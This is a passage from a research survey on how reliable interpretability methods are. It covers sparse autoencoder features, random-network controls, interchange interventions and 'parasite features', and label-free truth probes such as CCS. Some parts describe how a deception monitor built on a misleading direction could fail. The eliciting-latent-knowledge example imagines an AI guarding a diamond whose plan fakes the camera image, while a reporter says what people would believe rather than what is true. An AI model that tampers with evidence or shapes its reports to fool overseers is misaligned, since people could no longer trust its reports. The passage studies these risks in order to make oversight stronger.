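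If the activations spread evenly in all directions around the plane, the two dictionaries are equally good overall, and which one the SAE learns depends on its random starting weights. But if all the activations lay along the first SAE's three directions, that SAE would need only one entry to represent each activation, while the second would need two, so training would favour the first dictionary. So even when a network determines the plane, whether it also determines the axes depends on how its activations lie within that plane.

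Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data built from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty were unrelated to one another, and SAEs recovered them nearly perfectly in every run. The other 20 lay in a single plane, and the SAE features representing them had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25.

They caution that unstable features in real models may have other causes too. The recurring subspace in GPT-2 is also much larger than a plane. By their measure, the unstable features effectively occupy about 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Knowing that a feature lies somewhere in a space of that size tells us little about what it means.

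### Whether matching features have matching effects

Two features can point in the same direction and still be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what happens when a researcher removes them. Li worked with DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that process images. Li removed one feature, recorded the change δ in the model's output, and then did the same with the feature's match in an SAE with another seed, which gave the change δ′. A pair passed if

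Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25,

where the sums run over the test images. A match whose removal has the right effect at half the strength would just pass.

| Model and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |

Chance cannot explain these passes. Li also matched features with those of SAEs whose directions stayed random throughout training, and none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained features either, a control Li added after obtaining the main results.

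But similarity did not guarantee a matching effect. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 512 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both their directions and their encoder weights, and 208 of them failed. A formula for the difference between what two features add to the layer helps to explain why:

difference = 1 + r² − 2rcρ.

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two features' directions, ρ is the similarity of their entries across all parts of the images, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If two features have identical directions and equal strength but ρ is 0.8, the difference is 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4, which is above the limit of 0.25. Applying the same limit to this difference predicted the result of the full test for about 99% of pairs.

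The reappearance rate of 0.75 for GPT-2 is based only on directions, so it probably overstates how many features a researcher could swap between SAEs. But Li's figures come from image models, and the gap may be larger or smaller in language models.

### Features in networks with random weights

The other prediction was that an SAE should find little in an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the models' weights with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations and had another language model describe a sample of the features. They scored each description by how well it identified the tokens on which the feature was active.

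In the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. The scores differed more in the smallest models. A high average score therefore does not show that an SAE has found anything the network learned.

Heap and colleagues also ran the trained models with a new random embedding each time a token occurred, so that the same word no longer had a consistent representation, and the scores fell nearly to chance. This suggests that the high scores depended on each word having a consistent representation. A network with random weights still responds consistently to each word and keeps different words apart, so an SAE can find a feature for a particular word. Such a feature is easy to describe, but the description is about the text. The alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues fitted to untrained models presumably succeeded for a similar reason.

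Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely run the same method on a randomised network. They also recommend measuring how abstract the features are, and as a first attempt they calculated the entropy of the tokens that activate each feature. This entropy is 0 for a feature that activates on a single token and grows as its activity spreads over more tokens. It rose from layer to layer in trained networks, but in randomised ones it was mostly lower and did not rise.

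Recurrence also distinguishes trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although the feature descriptions could still score highly. A researcher who judged the SAEs by their descriptions alone would not have noticed that the features changed from run to run.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed related to the task. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

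Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability research produces similar false discoveries, but for a deeper reason. Several incompatible explanations often fit a neural network's recorded activations equally well, and correcting for multiple tests, which solves the problem with the salmon, can't distinguish between them.

Méloux and colleagues call an interpretability task *identifiable* if one of the allowed explanations fits better than all the others. Whether a task is identifiable depends on which explanations the researcher allows, which questions about the network those explanations must answer, and how the researcher measures their errors. Once the researcher has made these three choices, the network determines which explanation is best, but Méloux and colleagues do not think there is one correct way to choose.

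As a minimum safeguard, they turn the comparison with random networks into a significance test. The researcher applies her method to the trained network and to B randomised copies, then calculates

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a result is significant at the usual 5% level only if the trained network beats every copy.

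Méloux and colleagues tried this test on linear probes for the language model BERT. Probes that predicted whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on randomised copies of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed in the middle layers. These probes used labels, but the test works the same way for an SAE.

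Méloux and colleagues describe this test as a very low bar. A result that passes depends on the trained weights, but it may still have several explanations.

### What recovery has to assume

Researchers faced this problem before they applied SAEs to language models. Many hoped that a network could learn without labels the separate factors behind images, such as the colour and position of an object. Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that this is impossible without assumptions about the data or the method. For any set of independent factors, there are infinitely many ways to mix them into new variables that have the same distribution and could have produced the same data.

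Suppose two independent factors each follow a standard bell curve. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud of points. If we rotate the axes by 30°, each new axis mixes the two factors, but the cloud looks the same. A method without labels uses only the data, so it cannot determine which axes are the original ones.

SAEs add the assumption that only a few features are active at a time. That assumption alone does not determine which features an SAE uses for an activation. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two SAEs can have the same dictionary and rebuild activations equally accurately, yet use different features for the same activation. In the example of the plane, a dictionary containing all six directions could rebuild (1.5, 0.87) in either of the two ways given above, with two entries each time.

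Nelson and colleagues also prove that two SAEs must nearly agree, apart from the order and sign of their features, under these conditions:

- **Accurate reconstruction.** Both SAEs rebuild almost every activation with little error.
- **Distinct directions.** If z is any list of entries that uses only the features active on two typical inputs, and D is the dictionary, then (1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖² for some small δ. This prevents directions from cancelling out.
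- **Varied combinations.** No feature is active on every input, and no two features always occur together.
- **Varied strengths.** Within each combination, the entries take a wide enough range of values.

The dictionary with six directions violates the second condition. Subtracting one way of rebuilding (1.5, 0.87) from the other gives a z whose nonzero entries are 2, 1, −2 and −1, so ‖z‖² is 10. Since both ways rebuild the same point, ‖Dz‖² is 0, which is possible only if δ is at least 1.

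A researcher can encourage the first two conditions through the design of the SAE, but the last two depend largely on the network and its inputs. So in principle the network can determine the features, but only if its activations are varied enough.

Nelson and colleagues changed the standard SAE to meet the conditions better. They allowed negative entries, added a penalty for directions that are not distinct enough, and used a more powerful encoder. They then measured the overlap between two SAEs, meaning the share of features active in either that were active in both. On artificial data with 4,096 known directions, the overlap rose from 11% to 99.7%. On activations from Pythia 160M, it was 40% for the standard SAE, 38% with all the changes, and 63% when negative entries were the only change. They suspect that the remaining difficulty lies in training the more powerful encoder. The theoretical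 guarantee has not yet produced reliable agreement on a real language model.

Peng and colleagues prove a stronger result, but they also assume more. They assume that a network builds each activation from at most K directions in a fixed set, that every combination of K directions occurs with freely varying strengths, and that the directions are distinct enough. Under these assumptions, no similarly well-behaved dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than K features at a time, and a dictionary with fewer features in total would sometimes need at least 2K at a time.

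The assumption about combinations often fails in language. In the earlier verb example, an SAE may do better with directions for combinations such as "second person past" than with the network's own directions. This is consistent with the theorem, because a verb form is not marked for both first and second person, so some combinations never occur. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not prove that atomic features exist.

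### What the network determines and what the method determines

The type of SAE also affects how many features recur. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest entries, while SAEs with a penalty work like the basic SAE described earlier.

| Type of SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
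| With a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

A researcher can therefore get more agreement by choosing the SAE with a penalty, but its reconstruction will be less accurate. Agreement between runs is not enough to show that the features come from the network. Principal component analysis has no random starting point, so it always returns the same directions for the same data, whether or not the network uses them. Agreement is better evidence if the runs could have produced different features and if the agreement disappears in a network with random weights. The stable features in GPT-2 meet both conditions.

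The network therefore seems to determine the directions of many common features, and some subspaces in which different SAEs find different axes. The method determines those axes, the number of features and how finely they divide the activations. It also has some influence on which inputs activate a feature, since features with similar directions in different SAEs can activate on different inputs.

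Training more SAEs cannot show what a feature should be called. The name "deception" could be wrong even if the feature recurred in every SAE and removing it always had the same effect.

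## Does a successful intervention show that the network uses the meaning?

If a network's own use of a state fixes what the state means, researchers need a way to observe that use, and they usually rely on interventions. They swap part of a state between two inputs, and if the output changes as they predicted, they conclude that the network uses that part. The theorem on unrestricted maps makes this conclusion unsafe when the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Linear maps are more restricted, because they cannot send each activation to an arbitrary point, but even a swap along a single direction can have the predicted effect through a connection that plays no part in the network's normal operation.

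### A direction made of two unrelated parts

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explained how this can happen. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with the activation (1, 0) for input A and (−1, 0) for input B. The first neuron distinguishes the inputs but does not affect any later layer. The second neuron is 0 for both inputs, though any other value would change the output. Swapping either neuron's value alone between the inputs therefore leaves the output unchanged.

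A swap along the direction halfway between the two neurons, (0.71, 0.71), does change the output. A's position along this direction is 0.71 and B's is −0.71, so to give B the position of A we add 1.41 times the direction:

(−1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 1).

The second neuron is now 1, which it was for neither input. This changes the output, even though the second neuron does not distinguish A from B. Only the first neuron does, and it has no effect on the output. Someone who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the network uses the direction changed by the intervention to tell A from B. Makelov and colleagues call the first neuron's direction *causally disconnected* and the second's *dormant*.

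They also built a complete network of this kind. It turns an input x into three hidden neurons with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The output therefore always equals the input, which reaches it through the third neuron. These are the results when the network runs on 1 and receives part of its state from a run on 5:

| Part swapped | Hidden neurons afterwards | Output |
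|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction halfway between the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Judged by the output alone, the halfway direction is as good as the neuron that normally carries the signal.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small, using the indirect object identification task, in which the model must complete a sentence with the name that is not repeated. Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. Some components in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and components in layers 9 to 11 use that record to pick the other name. The record travels in the *residual stream*, a running total to which every layer adds its output.

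Layer 8 also contains a block of 3,072 neurons that contributes almost nothing to this task. The block outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity cannot affect anything later. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation from the results of swaps, still found a direction in this block that seemed to carry the position of the repeated name.

Makelov and colleagues measured by what percentage each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. At 0% the preference is unchanged, and above 100% the model usually prefers the wrong name, as it should after a successful swap.

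| Part swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole block slightly strengthened the right answer, but swapping a single direction inside the block weakened it considerably. Most of that weakening disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers. In the residual stream, however, all three swaps had similar effects.

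Overfitting does not explain the result, because the test sentences had different names, objects, places and wording from the training sentences. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. They consider the residual stream a safer place for such swaps because everything the model computes at a token has to pass through it.

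### Whether the effect is an error

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include some of the developers of DAS, accept in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that these effects occur. They reject the word "illusion" and regard the effects as facts about how networks distribute information.

Wu and colleagues mainly argue that the test of removing the disconnected part would also reject good directions. In the network with three neurons, everyone agrees that the third neuron carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which cannot affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which can. When Wu and colleagues kept only the second part and swapped its value from an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1, the output was 1.8 instead of 5.

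That figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues describe a swap along the line through that part, which means rescaling it to length 1, and the output is then 5. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling should make the third neuron look worse, but here it makes it look better. The halfway direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because only one line is left once we remove everything that cannot affect this network's single output. So both the good direction and the bad one pass the test here.

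The broader argument does not depend on this example, because a network's activations vary in many ways that later layers ignore, and a good direction need not be perpendicular to all of them. We also cannot dismiss the halfway direction just because the swap creates a state that no input produces. Every input to the small network gives a state of the form (x, 0, x), so swapping the third neuron, which gives (1, 0, 5), also creates a state that no input produces.

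Wu and colleagues add that one computation can have several correct descriptions. For instance, x − x + x equals x, and we can treat either the first x or the last as the source of the result. Makelov and colleagues concede this for their small network, where rotating the hidden layer would give the halfway direction the third neuron's role. They reply that in GPT-2 a similar rotation would have to mix the block's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate components of the model.

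The GPT-2 results themselves are less disputed. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and obtained an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the block. They take the 4% to mean that DAS found nothing. They also criticise the measure based on preference, because a swap that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 reduces the preference by about 50% without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues argue that one component rarely decides an answer alone, and that three components with effects of this size would change it.

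In another experiment, on a larger GPT-2 model, Makelov and colleagues found directions that often changed the facts the model gave, such as making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Removing the disconnected part again eliminated the effect. But they had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to produce one particular answer, and that a direction worth interpreting should work for facts it was not trained on.

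*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) takes a different precaution by dividing the activation space into parts that depend on one another as little as possible before swapping them. In the first example above, A's positions along the halfway direction and the direction perpendicular to it are both 0.71, and B's are both −0.71. Each position determines the other, so the method would not choose this division. But it would also not separate the small network's third neuron from its first, because the two always have the same value. Requiring low dependence helps prevent impossible combinations, but it can rule out a good direction when the network stores the same information twice.

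### When gender seems to control the verb

The exchange suggests a simple safeguard of requiring a high IIA on new examples. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that this is not enough, even when the maps are linear. The team includes all four people who proved the theorem on unrestricted maps.

One thought experiment starts with a competent English language model. It writes "The key next to the counter is" but "The keys next to the counter are", so some direction in its states influences whether the next verb is singular or plural. A second model is identical except for one extra neuron, which is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. This neuron has no outgoing connections, so the second model behaves exactly like the first.

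A researcher then tests an absurd hypothesis, that the model uses a singular verb for masculine subjects and a plural verb for feminine ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". She chooses a direction at 45° between the new gender neuron and the direction for the verb. If two sentences' positions along this direction differ enough, replacing the position of a sentence about a man with that of a sentence about a woman makes the verb plural. This seems to confirm that gender controls the verb, although the gender neuron is not connected to anything.

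Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. It combines two directions that the model does not connect: a *discriminative direction*, which separates the inputs into two groups, and a *steering direction*, which changes the output. They admit that it is hard to define exactly when two directions are unconnected. They suggest it is enough for the directions to concern unrelated properties, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number, or for moving a state along one not to change the effect of the other.

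### Reading along one direction and writing along another

A linear map makes parasites easier to find than a rotation does. Under any linear map, swapping one coordinate has this effect:

new state = receiving state + (difference in position along r) × w.

The map reads how the two inputs differ along r and writes that difference into the state along w. A rotation uses the same direction for r and w, but a general linear map can use different directions and make w longer to amplify the effect.

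Suppose we describe each state by two numbers, its position along the gender direction and its position along the verb direction. Masculine subjects give (−1, −3) and feminine subjects give (1, −3). The model writes a singular verb if the second number is below −1 and a plural verb if it is above 1.

With the direction at 45°, swapping from the feminine state into the masculine one adds (1, 1) and gives (0, −2), so the verb stays singular. No other angle would raise the second number more. But a linear map can read along r = (1, 0) and write along w = (1, 3). The states differ by 2 along r, so the swap adds (2, 6) and gives (1, 3), and the verb becomes plural.

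Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists under three conditions:

- **Discrimination.** Along the discriminative direction, all states in one group lie above a threshold *D* and all states in the other lie below −*D*.
- **Steering.** Along the steering direction, any state above a threshold *S* produces one output, and any state below −*S* produces the other.
- **Separation.** The two directions are not parallel, and gap / spread > (max + *S*) / 2*D*.

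*Gap* is the smallest distance between an ordinary state and a steering threshold, *spread* is the largest difference within a group along the discriminative direction, and *max* is the largest distance from 0 to any ordinary state along the steering direction. In the example, *S* is 1, *gap* is 2 and *max* is 3. If the gender positions vary between 0.9 and 1.1 in size, *spread* is 0.2 and we can set *D* to 0.8. The left side is then 10 and the right side is 2.5, so the condition holds.

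The third condition ensures that a swap between groups moves the state far enough to change the output, and that a swap within a group does not. That unchanged output agrees with the hypothesised algorithm only if the model's ordinary output already did, and a model that writes "the woman is" does not follow the absurd rule. In the gender example, the theorem therefore explains the swaps between men and women but not those between two women.

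A similar theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions. Because a rotation cannot amplify, *D* itself must exceed *max* + *S*, and the groups must also be compact along the steering direction. In the example, *D* is 0.8 but would have to exceed 4.

### Experiments on verbs, sums and reviews

Sutter and colleagues tested the absurd rule on Pythia 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They trained the maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 others. Their more flexible maps rotate the whole state and then stretch a single plane within it. These maps gave a subject's gender strong control over the verb across the model's layers. Maps that only rotate the state gave it weaker and less consistent control.

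The results were similar in Qwen2 1.5B. At the best layer for each type of map, swaps multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17 with the stretch and by about 8 without it. But in GPT-2 Medium, plain rotations did as well as the more flexible maps, with factors of about 13 and 12. The researchers leave open whether the rotations found parasites there, but allowing only rotations would not have prevented this result.

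The second task is more worrying because its hypothesis is plausible, whereas nobody would seriously propose that gender determines the number of a verb. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4, writes down 1 and carries 1 to the tens. The hypothesis, taken from an established interpretability benchmark, is that Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of such sums right, also has a variable for whether to carry. If so, replacing that variable's value in 27 + 64 with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the model's answer from 91 to 81.

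Researchers had failed to find this variable using rotations alone. When Sutter and colleagues added the stretch, they found a direction that passed the test on held-out sums. But the same method could also make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. For example, a swap could turn 91 into 88, although no sensible method of addition changes the answer by 3 when there is a carry. The method would evidently have found a "carry variable" whether or not Llama has one, so finding it is very weak evidence that Llama does.

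A third task used sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding. Overall, the sentiment is", which the model should complete based on the adjectives. But after training on 600 pairs, swapping a state from a sentence about food into one about entertainment made the intended wrong answer 37 times more likely relative to the right one. The test sentences used nouns and adjectives that did not occur in training. Testing on new words had shown that the non-linear maps for indirect objects generalized poorly, but it did not expose this parasite, because a general difference between food and entertainment applies to new foods too.

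### How to recognise a parasite

Parasite features do not require a part of the state that later layers ignore. The model may use the discriminative direction for something else, as it uses a subject's gender to choose between "he" and "she". The steering direction need not be dormant either, so a swap may produce a state that the model also reaches in normal operation. Makelov and colleagues' test, which removes the disconnected part, may therefore miss a parasite feature. Sutter and colleagues regard the earlier effect as a special case of their own.

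Wu and colleagues' defence is also weaker here. The small network does copy its input, so it is reasonable to say that it does so in two ways. But Pythia does not choose verbs by gender, so a swap that seems to reveal such a rule does not give us an alternative description of anything Pythia does.

To examine a suspected parasite, Sutter and colleagues moved the states of test inputs to points across the plane that the map had found and recorded how the output changed at each point. For the verb rule and the carry, the two groups of inputs differed along one diagonal of the plane, but the output changed along the other. In the same test on real subject-verb agreement, the inputs differed along the same direction that changed the output. Singular subjects already lay in the region that produced singular verbs, and plural subjects in the region that produced plural verbs.

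They also removed the whole plane for the carry from Llama's states. Its accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. If Llama needed this plane to carry, its accuracy should have fallen much further. They note that models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that Llama doesn't need the plane. The result also doesn't rule out a carry variable stored in a non-linear form.

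Sutter and colleagues still recommend using flexible maps where simple ones fail, since rotations may miss what a model stores in a more complicated way. But they recommend checking each apparent success for parasites.

### Several explanations of one small network

Even without misleading directions, more than one explanation of the same network can pass the tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines this in networks small enough for a computer to try every candidate explanation. One of them has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

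The study compares two ways of explaining a network. Researchers can start with an algorithm and look for its variables in the network, as they do with DAS. Or they can start with a *circuit*, a part of the network that produces the right outputs by itself, and then work out what each of its neurons computes. Both approaches gave several perfect answers for the XOR network:

- **Circuits.** Many different parts of the network computed XOR without error.
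- **Readings of a circuit.** The neurons of a single circuit fitted several combinations of logic gates.
- **Algorithms.** The researchers tested two algorithms, and both reached an IIA of 100%.
- **Locations.** Each algorithm matched several different groups of neurons.

With two inputs and one output, such a network has 2 × 3 + 3 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, candidate ways to keep some and delete the rest. But XOR has only four possible inputs, so the test has only 16 pairs of inputs for a swap. A task with more inputs would give wrong explanations more chances to fail, so we can't infer from this network how many explanations a language model would allow.

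The researchers looked for the algorithms only in groups of whole neurons, with no rotation, so even stricter limits on the map than those in DAS do not guarantee a single explanation.

The paper considers whether we need a single explanation. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that serves the purpose. Philosophers also accept several explanations of one event when these answer different questions or leave out different details. But the paper holds the question and the level of detail constant, and counts two explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Someone who wants to know how this network computes XOR would then have several conflicting answers.

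### When two explanations are the same

Some of these conflicts may only be apparent. Two neurons described earlier, max(0, x − y) and max(0, y − x), compute XOR when a network adds their outputs. If we write 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, the last step is OR, since the output is 1 when either neuron is 1. If we swap the labels for both neurons, the last step is NAND, since the output is 1 unless both are 1. Swapping the labels for only one neuron gives two more readings. The four readings use different combinations of gates but differ only in notation.

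We need a criterion for when two explanations are the same, so that we can tell real differences from differences in notation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two explanations are equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. By this criterion, the four readings above are one explanation, because any network that fits one fits the others after a change of labels.

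Nobody can check every possible model, so Sun and Toneva developed an approximate test of whether two models share an explanation. The test doesn't require knowing what the explanation is.

1. Make a variant of each model by altering components that do not matter for the task.
2. Measure how well a linear transformation can turn one model's states into another's.
3. Check whether each model is closer to its own variant than to the other model.
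4. Repeat this many times.

If the two models work the same way, their own variants should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If their own variants are always closer, the score is 0.

They tried this on the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and made 100 transformers for each. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate. Pairs of models with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 for pairs with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 for pairs where one model sorted and the other counted. So models that behave almost identically can work in measurably different ways.

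The test also separated real language models by family, GPT-2 or Pythia. On the indirect-object task, the average score was at least 0.73 within each family and 0.13 between them. Earlier studies of these models' circuits had found the same division.

This answers part of the problem well, since it shows that "the same explanation" can have a testable meaning. But researchers still have to choose a method first. To make variants, they have to know which components matter, and in the XOR network many different circuits answered that question perfectly. The similarity measure allows only linear transformations. The criterion also depends on which maps count in deciding whether a model "fits" an explanation. If all maps count, the theorem on unrestricted maps implies that sorting and counting are equivalent for every network that meets its conditions. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that their criterion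 gives absurd results unless researchers first settle the level of detail at which an explanation describes a model.

### What a passed test establishes

A successful swap shows that the network's states differ between the inputs along the direction the map reads, and that changing the state along the direction the map writes alters the output as predicted. It doesn't show that the network normally connects the two directions.

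The second fact is enough for some purposes. A developer who can reliably make a model answer truthfully by changing its state may not care whether the model would ever make that change by itself. But a monitor for deception only reads the state. It will be useful in new situations only if the difference it reads is connected with what makes the model deceive, and a parasite would give no reason to expect that connection.

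Several further checks can narrow the gap, though each has a weakness.

| Check | What counts against the reading | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole component | The effect disappears | Also transfers everything else in the component |
| Remove the direction | The model does the task as well as before | Other parts may compensate |
| Record outputs across the plane | The inputs differ along one direction and the output changes along another | Covers only the plane that the map found |
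| Train the same kind of map to produce an absurd effect | It succeeds equally well | Does not show that the reading is false |

The first check would expose the rule about gender and verbs, because a model that receives the entire state for "the woman" still writes "is". It would help less with the carry, because the entire state for 18 + 11 contains much more than whether to carry.

The last check is the most informative about the method. A developer studying deception might find that swapping a direction between honest and deceptive runs makes a model's answers false. To apply the check, she can train a map of the same kind to make the difference between honest and deceptive runs control something irrelevant, such as whether the model answers in English or French. If that works just as well, her first result gives her little reason to think that the model uses this direction to deceive.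 If it fails on new examples while the original swap succeeds, she has much better evidence that the model itself connects the direction with false answers.

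## Can a reading be told apart from its rivals?

Even if a model connects a direction with false answers, the direction may represent something other than falsehood. In the examples a researcher used to find it, the false answers may also have been unlikely or have broken an instruction. If two readings agree on every training example, researchers can tell them apart only by using cases where they disagree. Researchers have looked hardest for such cases when searching for a direction that represents truth. The same problem is worse for language models used as decoders to describe activations in words.

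### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor receives a camera's picture and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system carries out the plans whose predicted pictures look good to people. But a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera can also produce a good picture.

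The predictor could hardly predict what a tampered camera would show unless its internal state reflected the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a *reporter*, a decoder that reads this state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the correct answers for plans simple enough to follow.

Training could produce a *direct translator*, which converts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault. Training could instead produce a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the plan.

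| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief visibly takes it | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | "No" | "Yes" | "Yes" |

The training set contains only cases like the first two rows, where both reporters have the same loss. If a few cases like the third are included by mistake with the wrong label, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the error.

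One proposed remedy is to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how this could fail. A reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that fit the video. Its answers would depend heavily on the state without conveying what the state represents.

### Looking for truth without labels

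If human labels cause the trouble, one could try to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed one such method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They reasoned that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and that few other features share this logical structure.

CCS turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻), and records the model's activation for each. It then subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. Finally, it trains a linear probe to give each text a probability p of being true. The loss for one question is

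L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is 0 if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second rewards confidence, because without it the probe could get a loss of 0 by outputting 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, two outputs of 0.5 give 0.25, and 1 and 0 give 0.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after correcting for their preference for particular answers, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. These averages cover five models and exclude a sixth because it had trained on most of the datasets. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real one. This reduced the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed accurate, at 83.8%.

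The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, so this last step needed labels, although they describe a possible way to avoid using them. Lässig's networks with two output neurons had the same symmetry.

### Other features with the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that truth isn't special in the way that CCS requires. Take any yes/no property h of the questions, for instance whether a question has an even number of letters. Let the probe answer p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss becomes

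[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0,

and the second is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. Counting letters therefore achieves a perfect loss. A second theorem shows that any CCS probe can be transformed into one that tracks an arbitrary property with the same loss, provided that one first corrects a slight bias in the loss towards low probabilities.

These proofs don't show that a linear probe can express every such property, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added distracting properties to film reviews and checked what label-free methods learned from the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model.

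In the first experiment, each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The methods did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Two simpler methods, principal component analysis and clustering, separated the prompts by the added word instead. Many of the CCS probes also did this, with 100% accuracy, but others didn't. The probes differed only in their random starting weights.

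In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's. In another version, Alice answered questions about the topic of a text correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. For new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would be expected to give, although she had expressed no opinion on those texts. This is close to the human simulator, except that the simulated person is a character in the prompt.

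Even the result about Alice's explicit opinion has a rival reading, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The prompt contains "positive" or "negative" once in Alice's opinion and once in the proposed answer. The probe may track what Alice thinks or only whether the two words match.

### What happens when a sentence contains "not"

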